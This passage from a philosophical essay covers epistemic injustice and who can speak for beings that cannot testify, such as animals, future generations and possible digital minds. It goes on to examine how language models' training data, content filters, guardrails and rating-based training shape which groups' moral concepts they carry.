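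There may also be no final answer to reach. Haslanger (2023) argues in *Situated Knowledge and Situated Values* that values depend partly on the path a society has taken. Nobody could value rock music before the electric guitar existed, or work out in advance what justice would require once doctors could assist reproduction. She thinks values can still be objective, but that people cannot discover them by theory alone. If she is right, an assembly could be correct about what its own society owes carers without settling the question for every later society. This view fits MacAskill's exploratory world better than Ord's hope for a "final answer".

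An assembly that followed this procedure might conclude that a society's duty to give carers a real chance to stop comes before its duty to pay them a wage. Experts who began with wage rates could reach the same conclusion, but would have less reason to look for it.

### Who decides where the margins are?

Longino objects that standpoint theorists have no noncircular way to decide which standpoints deserve privilege. To know whose lives to start from, an inquirer must already know how power works, which is part of what she is trying to find out. Harding concedes that inquirers are not outside history and cannot simply pick out the best starting points. Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, treats it as an open question, for each project, which social locations make a difference. These need not be the familiar demographic ones, and Milanovich's examples include people who work overnight,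 in any city and for any employer.

The circle does less damage if marginalized lives supply only questions. An assembly that started from an unhelpful life would waste some time, but it would not have accepted anything false. Leaving out an important life would be worse. The assembly could let any group nominate itself and record which starting points led to questions that changed its conclusions, but this would still depend on people being able to make themselves heard. Harding says that her approach needs some movement and contact between the margins and the center, and that a totalitarian society would be unlikely to produce it.

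A related objection is that the examination never ends. If outsiders study the assembly's assumptions, someone should presumably study the outsiders' assumptions too, and any group can contain a smaller group that it has overlooked. *The self-undermining of feminist standpoint theory* (2025) points to Nancy Hartsock, who had changed her mind by 1998 and was writing of feminist "standpoints" in the plural and apologizing for blind spots like those she had found in Marx.

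The regress would be fatal if a sound conclusion needed a last examiner with no position of her own. Harding doesn't believe such a person exists. Groups can examine one another instead. Carers can question the economists' assumptions, the people they care for can question the carers' assumptions, and the economists can question both groups. Some errors will remain, as they do with every method, but the groups are unlikely to share all the same errors.

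### Does it collapse into relativism?

The political theorist Susan Hekman complained that standpoint theorists claim to give a more objective account of society but, as Wylie quotes her, "offer no argument as to why this is the case". Wylie replies by treating objectivity as a family of virtues that a claim can have, such as fitting the evidence, being consistent and explaining a lot. People can't maximize all of these at once, but they can ask which social positions help with which virtues on a given question. Wylie admits that this will not satisfy anyone who wants a foundation outside history.

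Harding accepts that people believe different things but rejects the view that their beliefs are equally good. The claim that women's uteruses wander around their bodies when they take math courses, she writes, is not as true as its denial. Kukla (2008) similarly describes objectivity as accountability to what is real, and argues that different standpoints can offer different access to reality.

Susan Haack and other critics have nearly the opposite worry, that feminist epistemologists confuse facts with values and accept only politically welcome conclusions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders call this a misreading because they want criticism from every side. That is a fair reply to the charge of censorship, though groups don't always live up to their principles. Elizabeth Anderson suggests a useful safeguard: the values guiding an inquiry must not prevent anyone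 from discovering that those values rest on a mistake. An inquiry into care would pass this test only if it allowed the conclusion that some carers are owed less than they think.

### Does it produce better answers?

Pinnick (2008), in *Science Education for Women*, calls the claim that women's participation improves science an "untested empirical thesis". The only study she found that came close to testing it did not demonstrate a causal connection between gender and science. She also thinks standpoint theory defeats itself, because if it succeeded, women would no longer be marginalized and would lose the advantage that marginalization gave them.

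That last argument is weak, because an advantage can disappear once it is no longer needed, and inquirers would then start from whoever was marginalized next. Pinnick's point about evidence is much stronger, even though she tests a slightly different claim from Harding's. Harding's claim is about where inquiry starts, not the sex of the inquirer. Supporters cite research on why there are so few women in science, where they say feminist researchers produced theories that fit the evidence better. But case studies chosen by supporters can't show how often the method fails.

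Researchers could test strong objectivity directly by giving 40 panels the same question about care, and randomly assigning half of them an agenda drawn from carers' lives and the other half one written by experts. Each panel would then predict how many carers would use a new scheme and how many would drop out. The results would show which agenda led to more accurate predictions, but not which panel was right about what societies owe carers. The case for using strong objectivity on that moral question still rests mainly on Harding's argument about shared bias.

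### When marginalized groups disagree

Family carers may want wages. Disabled people may want to choose their own helpers, and resent hearing their lives described as a burden. Migrant care workers may fear losing their jobs if families receive allowances. Pinnick calls the embrace of many conflicting standpoints a "Plethora Epistemology", and argues that scientists can't use it to choose between theories.

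Harding accepts that inquiry must start from lives that conflict. An assembly that is collecting questions can manage this by putting all three groups' questions on the agenda. The conflict can help, because each group has a reason to find what the others left out. Sometimes the groups' interests turn out to overlap. Milanovich imagines a wheelchair user who realizes that trans people share her need for a safe and accessible bathroom.

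Starting from marginalized lives will not settle the assembly's final decision. If the assembly can fund allowances or personal assistants but not both, it will need principles for comparing the claims, and those principles should not depend on who makes the claims.

### The point of view of the universe

The philosopher Alice Crary distrusts such principles. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, published in Radical Philosophy, she attacks longtermism, the movement associated with Ord and MacAskill that gives humanity's long-term future a high moral priority. She objects to its assumption that people can assess well-being from an abstract "point of view of the universe", a phrase from the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. That assumption lets longtermists compare outcomes across continents, species and millions of years. Crary argues that it also stops them from seeing injustice, because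 nobody can understand a structural wrong without knowing its history and the social mechanisms that sustain it.

Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with their time and money. Crary reports that the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer defend them by arguing that nothing in principle prevents effective altruists from evaluating movements for social change or using the qualitative methods of sociology. She answers that effective altruists' commitment to a god's-eye view undercuts this defense.

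Her answer is too quick, because a person can be impartial about whose interests count without being ignorant of anyone's circumstances. Someone who thinks the daughter's exhaustion matters exactly as much as a banker's has good reason to find out why she is so tired. Crary is more persuasive about inquiries that start by turning everything into a score. If the daughter and her brothers all rate their lives 7 out of 10, comparing the scores will show nothing wrong. An impartial reasoner could call that a bad measure and look for a better one. Crary would probably say that no score could capture the wrong, because it lies in how the family and the wider society treat the daughter.

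That dispute is partly about what justice is, and a better procedure won't settle it. But marginalized people have good reason to keep the impartial principle, whatever they think of the scores. The daughter relies on that principle when she asks why her brothers do less than she does.

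## Who can speak for beings that cannot testify?

The daughter can ask why her brothers do less, but an infant, a calf or someone who will be born in 2300 cannot. If moral correction depends on those who are wronged to name their experience, report it or resist, then wrongs against such beings may never come to light. This matters for a long reflection because, if civilization lasts anywhere near a billion years, almost everyone who lives with the reflection's irreversible choices will be born after the reflection ends.

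One reader in an online discussion among effective altruists raised this problem as an objection to Anderson's account of abolition. He argued that if only a group's own mass resistance could improve its treatment, countries would have no animal welfare or child welfare laws.

He is right about a claim that strong, but the laws are patchy, as a weaker claim would predict. The main American law on laboratory animals excludes rats and mice bred for research, which are most of the mammals that laboratories use. The law has protected children better, perhaps because every legislator was once a child. Some children can also testify. In 1874, ten-year-old Mary Ellen Wilson described her beatings to a New York court, and her case led to the first American society for preventing cruelty to children.

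### What each of them lacks

| Beings | What is missing | What a proxy can go on | How a mistake could come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some abused children | Concepts for what is happening | Their words and behavior | They learn the concepts later |
| Infants | Language, for now | Crying, growth, their carers' knowledge | They grow up and object |
| Some people with profound cognitive disabilities | Language | Expressions, choices, their carers' knowledge | Independent observers disagree |
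| Animals | Language | Choices, bodies, behavior | Tests contradict the proxy |
| Future people | Present existence | Forecasts and what people need now | They object, perhaps too late |
| Possible digital minds | Certainty that there is a subject at all | Their design, and speech that training has shaped | Nobody yet has a reliable test |

Abused children are the closest to the cases Fricker had in mind. A better vocabulary can help a child who already talks, but not an animal such as a mink. The philosopher Arlene Lo has applied the concept of hermeneutical injustice to abused children, and Bartlett (2022) responds to her account in *Children and Marginalization*.

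### Making a mink pay

Researchers can learn some of what animals want by making them work for it. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, used this method to examine a dispute about keeping mink in small wire cages on fur farms. Critics said the cages frustrated animals that would otherwise patrol long territories and dive for prey. Defenders said farmed mink were healthy and bred well, so they must have adapted.

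The researchers gave each of 16 mink a farm cage with doors to seven compartments. *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, a manuscript of the same paper, lists a shallow pool, a raised platform, a nest of hay, a tunnel, toys such as tennis balls, novel objects such as traffic cones, and an empty space. The researchers made the doors heavier and recorded what the mink would still push through.

Nielsen, Álvarez and colleagues reviewed the results for the European Food Safety Authority in *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (2025). The heaviest door that mink would push averaged 2,000 grams for the pool, 2,062 for food and 1,281 for toys. The experimenters also shut 14 mink out of certain compartments for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their urine. Cortisol rose by 50 percent when the mink lost access to food and by 34 percent when they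 lost the pool, but it didn't rise when they lost the nest or the empty space.

These animals came from more than 70 generations of captive mink, so their good health and successful breeding were poor evidence that they wanted nothing else. The defenders made much the same mistake as the investigator who took the cleaners' silence for contentment.

Later research complicates the result. In one experiment, mink worked as hard for a running wheel as for water, and studies have found conflicting evidence on whether access to water reduces repetitive behavior, a common sign of poor welfare. In another study, mink that grew up with a water bowl and then lost it behaved worse than mink that had never had one. The rise in cortisol may therefore be partly a response to losing a pool, which farmed mink don't experience because they never had one.

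The method also leaves the mink as what Medina calls an informant, because it can choose only among things that somebody has thought to put behind a door. Its choices also cannot settle whether making coats justifies caging mink. Still, the evidence against the cages has grown. Twenty-four years after the mink experiment, Nielsen and colleagues concluded that most of the problems they examined in fur animals could not be prevented or substantially reduced in the cages that farms were still using.

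### Can animals have a standpoint?

Josephine Donovan, a feminist literary scholar, thinks attentive people can learn a good deal from animals without running experiments. In 1990 she argued that animals plainly don't want people to kill and exploit them, writing, "If we listen, we can hear them." In 2006 she extended standpoint theory to animals, drawing on Lukács's idea that workers could come to understand capitalism because it treated them as things. Animals also show that they object to their treatment, but they can't organize around a shared analysis. Donovan concludes that human advocates have to put the animals' standpoint into words.

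If a standpoint is something a group achieves by reflecting together, then Donovan describes a human standpoint on animals' lives. It may still be correct, but its authority has to come from how well the advocates have observed the animals, since no advocate belongs to the group.

Paul-Mikhail Podosky argues in *Hermeneutical Injustice and Animal Ethics* (2018) that animals can suffer hermeneutical injustice. Fricker wrote about people who cannot make their own oppression intelligible. Podosky adds an "other-oriented" form, in which people fail to understand others' oppression because their concepts objectify the victims. His post *Conceptual Engineering and Structural Injustice* applies this to the concept of food. Someone who thinks of a pig as food may never ask what the pig's life is like, so Podosky thinks people have a duty to change what they count as food.

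Dieterle (2023), in *Other-Oriented Hermeneutical Injustice, Affected Ignorance, or Human Ignorance*, accepts that such an injustice is possible but thinks ignorance explains the animal case better. That seems right for many people who eat meat. They already have the concept of suffering and apply it to their dogs, but are unwilling to apply it to pigs.

Fricker's account of epistemic injustice seems to exclude animals. Lopez, in *Nonhuman Animals and Epistemic Injustice*, points out that victims on this account must care about being recognized as knowers, and it is doubtful that any animal does. A skeptic can treat an animal's cry like a thermostat reading, as a source of information rather than testimony. *A Posthumanist Social Epistemology* (2023) objects that requiring language for testimony is a human bias.

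Lopez avoids that argument by focusing on know-how. Older elephants help their herds survive droughts, and older grazing animals teach younger ones when and where to migrate. When poachers or hunters kill the old animals, the young lose knowledge they need. A forum could learn about this wrong without deciding whether elephants testify, because biologists can record how herds fare after their elders die.

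### What a mother knows

People who care for someone every day notice things that strangers miss. The philosophers Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan argue that a being's moral status depends on its psychological capacities, and that belonging to the human species does not raise it. They conclude that, judged by their own capacities, some humans with the most severe cognitive disabilities have no higher moral status than animals with similar capacities.

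Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities and does not speak, rejects both the conclusion and the way these philosophers reach it. She describes Sesha's love of music and her affection for the people around her. She argues that philosophers who compare people like Sesha to dogs or pigs often know little about the people they describe. She asks them to learn about anyone they use to make a philosophical point, and to admit what they don't know.

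Kittay is much better placed than Singer or McMahan to know what Sesha enjoys and whom she loves. But they also disagree about whether capacities determine moral status, and her knowledge of Sesha doesn't settle that. McMahan could say that if Sesha has greater capacities than he supposed, his argument was never about her. Kittay thinks the whole approach is mistaken, because a person's claim to care comes partly from being "some mother's child". Singer would ask why that relationship should count for so much more than a pig's capacity to suffer. He could also apply Kittay's advice to people who have never spent time with pigs.

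Sincere, devoted carers can still be wrong. In the early 1990s, many parents and teachers believed they were helping nonspeaking autistic people to type by supporting their hands, a method called facilitated communication. In 1993 Douglas Wheeler and colleagues tested 12 people who used it by showing each person and their helper pictures that the other couldn't see. When the pictures differed, the 12 never typed the name of their own picture, and sometimes typed the name of the helper's. The helpers had been writing the messages without realizing it.

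Kittay reports what she sees Sesha do rather than attributing statements to her. But an assembly that heard from a carer would have good reason to ask whether the carer was reporting what the person did or attributing statements to them.

### Guardians and trustees

Guardians also have the power to decide for the person they represent. Courts have traditionally told them either to serve that person's best interests or to choose what the person would have chosen. In 2014 the committee that oversees the UN's disability convention objected to the best-interests standard for adults. It said decisions should follow the best interpretation of a person's will and preferences when serious efforts fail to establish what that person wants.

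In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka similarly propose making domesticated animals citizens, who would express their preferences with the help of humans who know them well. Wild animals would form sovereign communities, and animals such as city pigeons would be residents without full citizenship. A dog's representative would therefore have to interpret the dog's preferences, while a wild herd's might mostly have to keep people off its land.

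Other writers want animals to take part more directly. The Dutch philosopher Eva Meijer proposes assemblies in which some beings speak for themselves and others have representatives, according to New Books Network's *Multispecies Assemblies*. *Can Democracy Hear the More-Than-Human* (2025) identifies a tension in proposals that rely on human proxies, because their supporters reject human-centered politics but depend on humans to say what other beings need. This is a weakness but hardly a reason to abandon proxies, since without them those needs would usually go unstated.

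A trustee's power can be fragile. In 2001 Israel's parliament set up a commission for future generations and let its head demand information and comment on bills. When his five-year term ended, parliament did not replace him. Future people could not complain, and the post was supposed to restrain the same legislators who let it lapse.

### Playing the part of the future

Researchers in Japan have tried assigning ordinary participants to speak for those who cannot testify, a method they call Future Design. In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) analyzed the decisions of 180 students in groups of three. Five groups made decisions one after another, like successive generations. Each had ten minutes to choose between 3,600 yen (Option A) and 2,700 yen (Option B) and to divide the money. Every time a group chose A, both options shrank by 900 yen for all the groups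 after it. The five groups would earn 13,500 yen in total if they all chose B, but only 9,000 if they all chose A, and the fifth group would then get nothing.

In seven of the 12 chains, one member of each group had to negotiate on behalf of the later groups. Groups in these chains chose B 60 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent in the chains without a representative. A questionnaire identified which students tended to be generous or fair to others. Among groups that included a less generous member, 13 of 21 chose B when they had a representative, compared with none of the nine that had no representative.

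The 60 decisions were not fully independent, because each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. Kamijo and colleagues also suspect that Japanese students may have done what they thought their professors wanted.

The representatives had a conflict of interest because their pay came from the present group's money. Choosing B cost each member 300 yen on average. Of the 33 representatives whose final view the researchers could identify, ten favored A, the option that hurt the people they represented.

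Results elsewhere have been mixed. *Future Design* (Saijo 2020) reports that in Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh, groups chose B 29 percent of the time with a representative and 31 percent without one. In rural Bogra, the figures were 86 and 74 percent. In another procedure, all three members chose first as the next generation and then as themselves, with a majority vote if the two choices differed. These groups chose B 85 percent of the time. Giving voters a second vote to cast for future generations had a smaller effect, raising B's share in simulated elections from about 9 to 17 percent.

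Everyone in these games knew that the later groups wanted money. The experiments therefore test whether a role makes people care more about a known interest, and can't show that it helps anyone discover an unknown one. *Rethinking Future Generations* argues that Future Design, among other approaches, assumes that future people will want what people want today. That assumption matters less for public debt or clean water than for redesigning human biology, which might change what people want.

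The Japan Economic Foundation's *Future Design* describes residents of the Japanese town of Yahaba who had played the part of a future generation. Six months later, they told interviewers that they had been able to reconcile that generation's interests with those of the present, but nobody from the future could confirm or deny this.

### How to catch a proxy's mistake

Removing a conflict of interest is easier than detecting an honest mistake. A forum could pay future people's representatives a fixed fee, bar fur farmers from speaking for mink, and keep legislators from leaving a trustee's post empty to abolish it in practice. It could also appoint two proxies with different interests. Suppose a farm's vet rates the harm of a cage at 3 out of 10 and an animal charity rates it at 8. At least one of them is wrong, so the forum would know to examine the cage's harm more closely.

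Agreement between two proxies would prove little, since both might overlook a smell that distresses mink but that humans barely notice. A forum should therefore ask each proxy for a prediction that the being's own behavior could contradict, such as how heavy a door the being will push open.

Some beings that cannot testify at first can later correct the people who spoke for them. Intersex people are born with sex characteristics that don't fit the usual definitions of male or female. From the 1990s, intersex adults campaigned against surgery that doctors had performed on them as infants with their parents' consent. Many of those doctors and parents had meant well. The adults' testimony gave later parents a reason to wait until a child could take part in the decision.

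Future people will also be able to object, but if a choice is irreversible, their objections will come too late to change it. This is a good argument for keeping options open, as MacAskill's viatopia is supposed to do. Keeping options open doesn't help animals, who will never be able to contradict their guardians, so their interests depend much more on tests and on outsiders' moral reasoning. Separate forums don't help them either, because animals can't meet to work out their own case.

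### Minds that might not be there

A mink very probably has experiences but can't describe them. Possible digital minds pose the reverse problem, because an AI system can describe experiences it may not have. Some philosophers doubt that its words count as testimony. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an argument by Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn that AI systems cannot make assertions.

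Training makes it difficult to interpret an AI system's statements about its own suffering. Developers train these systems on human writing, which is full of descriptions of pain, and then train them further to answer in particular ways. If a system would produce the statement "I am suffering" equally often whether or not it suffered, the statement would have a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it would not be evidence either way. A denial would be just as uninformative if the developer had trained the system to deny having feelings. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls a related difficulty the gaming problem, because systems that imitate human text can produce the usual signs of sentience without being sentient.

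Treating a human witness this way would be testimonial quieting. With humans, though, a listener has independent grounds for thinking that people suffer and that their reports depend on it. Researchers would need similar grounds for an AI system, perhaps from studying its internal workings, before they could give its words much weight.

Uncertainty about who has a mind also makes it hard to decide how many seats or votes each kind should have. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025), Eric Schwitzgebel supposes that moral concern should be proportional to a being's capacity for pleasure and pain, and that an insect has a millionth of a human's capacity. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, so together they would count for as much as 10¹³ people, over a thousand times the human population. An assembly that weighted votes this way would leave humans with almost none. Schwitzgebel notes that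 readers could reject the principles that lead to this conclusion. If digital minds were represented, a company might also gain influence by copying them.

### Chatbots for rivers

Some people now propose having AI systems speak for nature. Croce (2025), in *Chatbot Democracy*, suggests giving seats in democratic assemblies to AI agents that represent marginalized groups, and perhaps to agents that represent nonhuman creatures and ecosystems. Participedia's *Nature Perspectives* describes a method that already lets people converse with AI versions of animals, plants and ecosystems, which speak in the first person and draw on scientific evidence.

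An AI proxy could monitor a river constantly and would have no interest of its own in fishing there. But the evidence would not determine how the proxy should speak for the river. It could present the same fall in oxygen levels as an angry accusation or a patient request. *Probing More-Than-Human Representation in Crisis Resilience Planning* (2026) found that people could express nonhuman perspectives in planning without giving them a voice or a body. Once designers added either, the representation became highly sensitive to their choices.

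A fluent voice also makes it easy to forget who chose the words. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a mind that such language creates, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. As with facilitated communication, an audience might attribute the designer's words to the river.

The proxy's output would also change with its training. In 2023, according to Nautilus, leading language models mostly failed to identify cruelty in descriptions of fish farming. By November 2025, newer versions were more sensitive to it. A chatbot that spoke for farmed fish could have given different answers on those two dates although nothing had changed for the fish.

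Designers may also judge such voices by how well they persuade. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,654 American parents each read either a factual climate report, an AI-generated letter from a stranger in the future, or one from their own future child. Such a test can measure whether a letter moves parents, but not whether their child would have written it.

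An assembly could get much of the benefit without having an AI system impersonate animals. The system might instead report that oxygen in a river has fallen by a third and that trout have left one stretch, and list the likely causes. Anyone could check the oxygen level with a meter and the loss of trout with a fish count. The members would have to make the argument for the trout themselves.

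## Whose moral concepts do language models carry?

People can use a meter to check an AI system's output about the oxygen level in a river, but they have no instrument for checking its explanation of why the loss of the trout matters. A language model learns to predict text from a large body of human writing, so its moral ideas depend on who wrote that text and which parts its developers kept. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, and many add filters that block some requests and replies. A group's concepts can disappear at any of these stages.

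### Who writes the text

Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, scored 7,613 living languages on their strength in daily life and their presence online. They based the first score on the number of native speakers and whether parents pass the language on, and the second on the language's presence in places such as web pages, Wikipedia and public datasets. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little online text, while Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and a great deal of text for its size.

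About 2,000 languages, or 27 percent, scored above the median for daily life and below it for online presence. Khanna and Li call these languages Invisible Giants. The name overstates the size of most of them, since only a few hundred languages have at least a million speakers. Many of their speakers also write online in a second language, such as Indonesian for Javanese speakers, so their opinions may reach a model even if some of their concepts don't.

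The Invisible Giants are concentrated in formerly colonized regions. Even small European languages have a strong online presence, which Khanna and Li attribute largely to long-term investment by institutions.

The cleaners would still have this problem if they spoke English. They worked out what was wrong with their schedule by talking on a bus, while companies that sell scheduling software publish a great deal about flexible staffing.

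### What filters remove

Developers often build training data from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, using filters to remove text that looks hateful or obscene. Once a model is in use, programs called guardrails check requests and replies for harmful content. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters and three guardrails on English sentences from Common Crawl that mention gender or regional origin.

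The filters were Hatebase, a list of slurs; Shutterstock's list of sexual words; Dolma, a program that scores toxicity; and HateBERT, a language model retrained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which came from academic research. The sexual-word list and all three guardrails flagged some groups far more often than others.

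| Sentences that mention | Sexual-word list | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47.3% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Cisgender (not transgender) people | 48.5% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Western Europeans | 46.4% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Central Americans | 99.3% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

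The other three filters did not show this pattern. Dolma flagged only 8.1 percent of the Central American mentions, and Hatebase flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones.

Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged and 91.3 percent of what the guardrails flagged. One of these sentences compared a drag queen to the late activist Sylvia Rivera. The students wanted to keep 76 sentences for practical information, 54 for political viewpoints and 16 as first-person testimony.

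These figures are not estimates for the whole web, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The two students also disagreed about 15 percent of the time. The rates in the table supposedly cover only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, but then the four filters' rates for men would add up to at least 100 percent, and they add up to just 77. The rates probably don't cover all ordinary sentences about men either, since a list of sexual words would hardly flag half of those.

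The audit also did not control for topic. Web pages that mention women or transgender people may more often be pornography or escort advertising, which these systems are designed to catch. Researchers could separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the identity word by changing only that word in a sentence and checking whether the classification changes.

Even if topic explains most of the difference, the loss could matter. A woman's account of harassment can contain the same blocked words as an advertisement, so a word-list filter would remove both. But filters also remove abuse aimed at the same groups, so switching them off could make a model worse in another way.

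### Ratings, tests and the language of the question

After initial training, developers have people rate a model's answers and adjust the model toward the answers that score well. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, argue that this can replace the many voices in the training text with a single "neutral" voice that is really the dominant group's. Developers also compare models on standard tests. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (2025) found that the papers introducing 30 popular tests contain little information about who created the tests.

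Hiring different people may not be enough to fix this. Das, Guha and Semaan (2025), in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, used 19 datasets to train 38 models to judge whether Bengali text is positive or negative. Of these, 61 percent scored male identities more positively and 24 percent female identities. Most of the dataset makers were male, Muslim and Bangladeshi, but the study found no statistically significant link between their backgrounds and the models' biases. With only 19 datasets, it could easily have missed a moderate link, and its models were of an older kind than today's chatbots.

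A user's choice of language can also affect how a model writes about politics. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, asked 11 models to write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. Each model wrote passages supporting each of two sides, along with neutral passages, and the researchers measured where the neutral ones fell between the two sides. About 88 percent of the variation came from how the researchers worded each request. The other 12 percent was systematic, and of that part, language accounted for 62 percent and the choice of model for 12 percent.

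The differences between languages matched measures of cultural values no better than chance, so asking in Arabic does not simply bring out Arab opinion. The differences were much the same in every model, and the average of ten models predicted the eleventh's pattern with a correlation of 0.61. If all the models are equally alike, any two of them correlate at about 0.42, and by the earlier formula for correlated judges, 11 such models are equivalent to about two independent ones. Some of the similarity may come from the translated prompts, which were identical for every model, but someone who consults several models for different views may still keep getting the same one.

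### How far is a model from a population?

Researchers usually study a model's opinions by giving it survey questions. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with those of 60 American demographic groups, and Esin Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers with those of people in different countries. Mohammad Atari and colleagues found that GPT's answers most resembled those of people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries. Developers have since replaced all of those models.

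Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, use a distance from 0 to 1 for questions whose answers have a natural order. Suppose 40 percent of a country strongly agrees with a statement, 30 percent agrees, 20 percent disagrees and 10 percent strongly disagrees, while the model answers "agree". To match the model, the first 40 percent would have to move one step, the 20 percent one step and the last 10 percent two steps. That is an average of 0.8 steps per person. The longest possible move is three steps, so the distance is

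0.8 / 3 ≈ 0.27.

No other single answer would give a smaller distance. "Strongly agree" has a distance of 0.33 and "disagree" 0.40. A model that gives one answer can reach 0 only if everyone in the country gives that answer too, so part of any measured gap comes from disagreement among people.

Wedgwood and colleagues put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models: Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models' ordinary English answers were about 0.31 to 0.37 away from those of people in the countries studied. Translating the questions made three of the four models slightly worse. Asking GPT-5.4 to predict how someone from a particular country would answer reduced its average distance from 0.34 to 0.27. Models improved most on subjects such as religion and gender roles, and did worse on democracy and trust in institutions.

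Models therefore seem to contain more information about other people's opinions than their default answers suggest. *The Culture Within* (2026) supports this by finding that models' internal states are more alike for countries with similar survey answers, even after allowing for geography.

Predicting a group's answer can also hide disagreement within the group. In the gene drive example, 35 percent of the herding people supported the plan. A model that always gave the typical herder's answer would oppose it every time, leaving out the view of more than a third of the group. Wedgwood and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues arguing that replacing human participants with models can misrepresent identity groups. They also note that Durmus and colleagues got stereotyped justifications when they prompted a model to answer for a particular country.

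### Skewed opinions and missing concepts

Surveys measure opinions on questions that somebody has already put into words, so they do not measure hermeneutical gaps, which are missing concepts rather than skewed opinions. A hypothetical model from 1973 that reproduced the whole spread of American opinion would match the population exactly on every survey question, yet it would have no term for sexual harassment, because the surveys had none either. Conversely, a model with badly skewed opinions could have every concept it needed.

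Kay and colleagues distinguish four ways in which generative AI can contribute to epistemic injustice.

| Form | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified testimonial injustice | A model repeats prejudice from its training text | Asked for false claims, GPT-3.5 wrote that grieving parents of school-shooting victims were paid actors |
| Manipulative testimonial injustice | People use AI, or the suspicion of it, to discredit others | A candidate for Congress claimed that the video of George Floyd's murder was a deepfake |
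| Hermeneutical ignorance | A model misrepresents an experience that it lacks the background to interpret | An image generator showed Aztec warriors smiling for a group photo with Spanish conquistadors |
| Hermeneutical access injustice | A user's identity or language limits what she can find out | GPT-3.5 gave lower death tolls for an airstrike in Turkish than in Kurdish |

Their examples mostly involve systems from 2023, and the airstrike case concerns facts more than concepts.

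*A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) adds *generative hermeneutical erasure*, in which reliance on AI gradually displaces a culture's own ways of explaining things. Mollema's main example comes from the Akan people of Ghana, for whom *ntoro* is a spiritual inheritance children receive from their father. When he asked ChatGPT in July 2025 how fatherhood shapes children, along with three similar questions, none of the answers used the relevant Akan concepts. He points out that a model may be able to define *ntoro* and still not use it unless someone mentions it first.

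That distinction is useful, but four questions to one chatbot are weak evidence. Mollema agrees that models should not answer in Akan terms by default, and a question in English from a stranger gives them little reason to do so. Researchers would have to study people to test his claim that Ghanaians may lose these concepts.

*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) describes measuring this kind of erasure by comparing how often models mention or use different ways of making sense of things. A test for missing moral concepts could build on that:

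1. Members of a community choose a concept that they use and outsiders rarely know.
2. They write first-person accounts that fit the concept without naming it, and similar accounts that don't fit.
3. Researchers ask the model what is going on in each account, without giving it a list of answers to choose from.
4. They separately ask it to define the concept.
5. They repeat the test with equally rare concepts from a powerful group, such as bankers.

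Suppose the model defines both groups' concepts correctly 95 percent of the time, but when an account fits, the model offers the bankers' concept in 70 percent of cases and the community's in 20 percent. The model can define the community's concept, but a user who doesn't already know the word will rarely hear it. The accounts that don't fit would reveal whether the model applies the concept to everything.

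*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) comes fairly close to such a test. It uses 400 human-written cases to examine how 15 models handle unstated constraints on underprivileged people's lives, and concludes that the digital divide is partly a failure to recognize those constraints.

### Conversations that go too smoothly

Ramsoomair (2025), in *Pressing Matters*, fears that AI will remove the epistemic friction that Medina values. When people misunderstand each other, they often have to stop and ask what the other person meant, and may discover that they lack a concept. A model tends to supply a plausible reading and continue without asking. In one of her examples, a Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, and the site's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew, whereas a human listener who knew him might have asked what he meant.

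Ramsoomair considers the objection that AI's voice is bland only because the technology is immature, and that better training could teach models to reproduce many voices. She answers that even a perfect imitation would leave people with fewer chances to talk to one another directly. Her claim that these systems don't investigate their errors fits older chatbots better than current models, which can look things up and ask follow-up questions. Researchers could measure whether models ask for clarification as readily when the speaker's dialect or concepts are unusual.

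### Hummel's demand for evidence

Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, thinks philosophers often assume epistemic injustice without demonstrating it. He writes about AI in health care, but his challenge applies to language models generally. On Fricker's account, testimonial injustice requires prejudice. A doctor who believes a computer's risk score over her patient may trust computers too much without being prejudiced against the patient. If the score is more accurate than the patient on that question, she may not be making a mistake. Hummel adds that gaps in shared concepts are not unjust in themselves, and that even a real epistemic injustice has to be weighed against other goods, such as better treatment.

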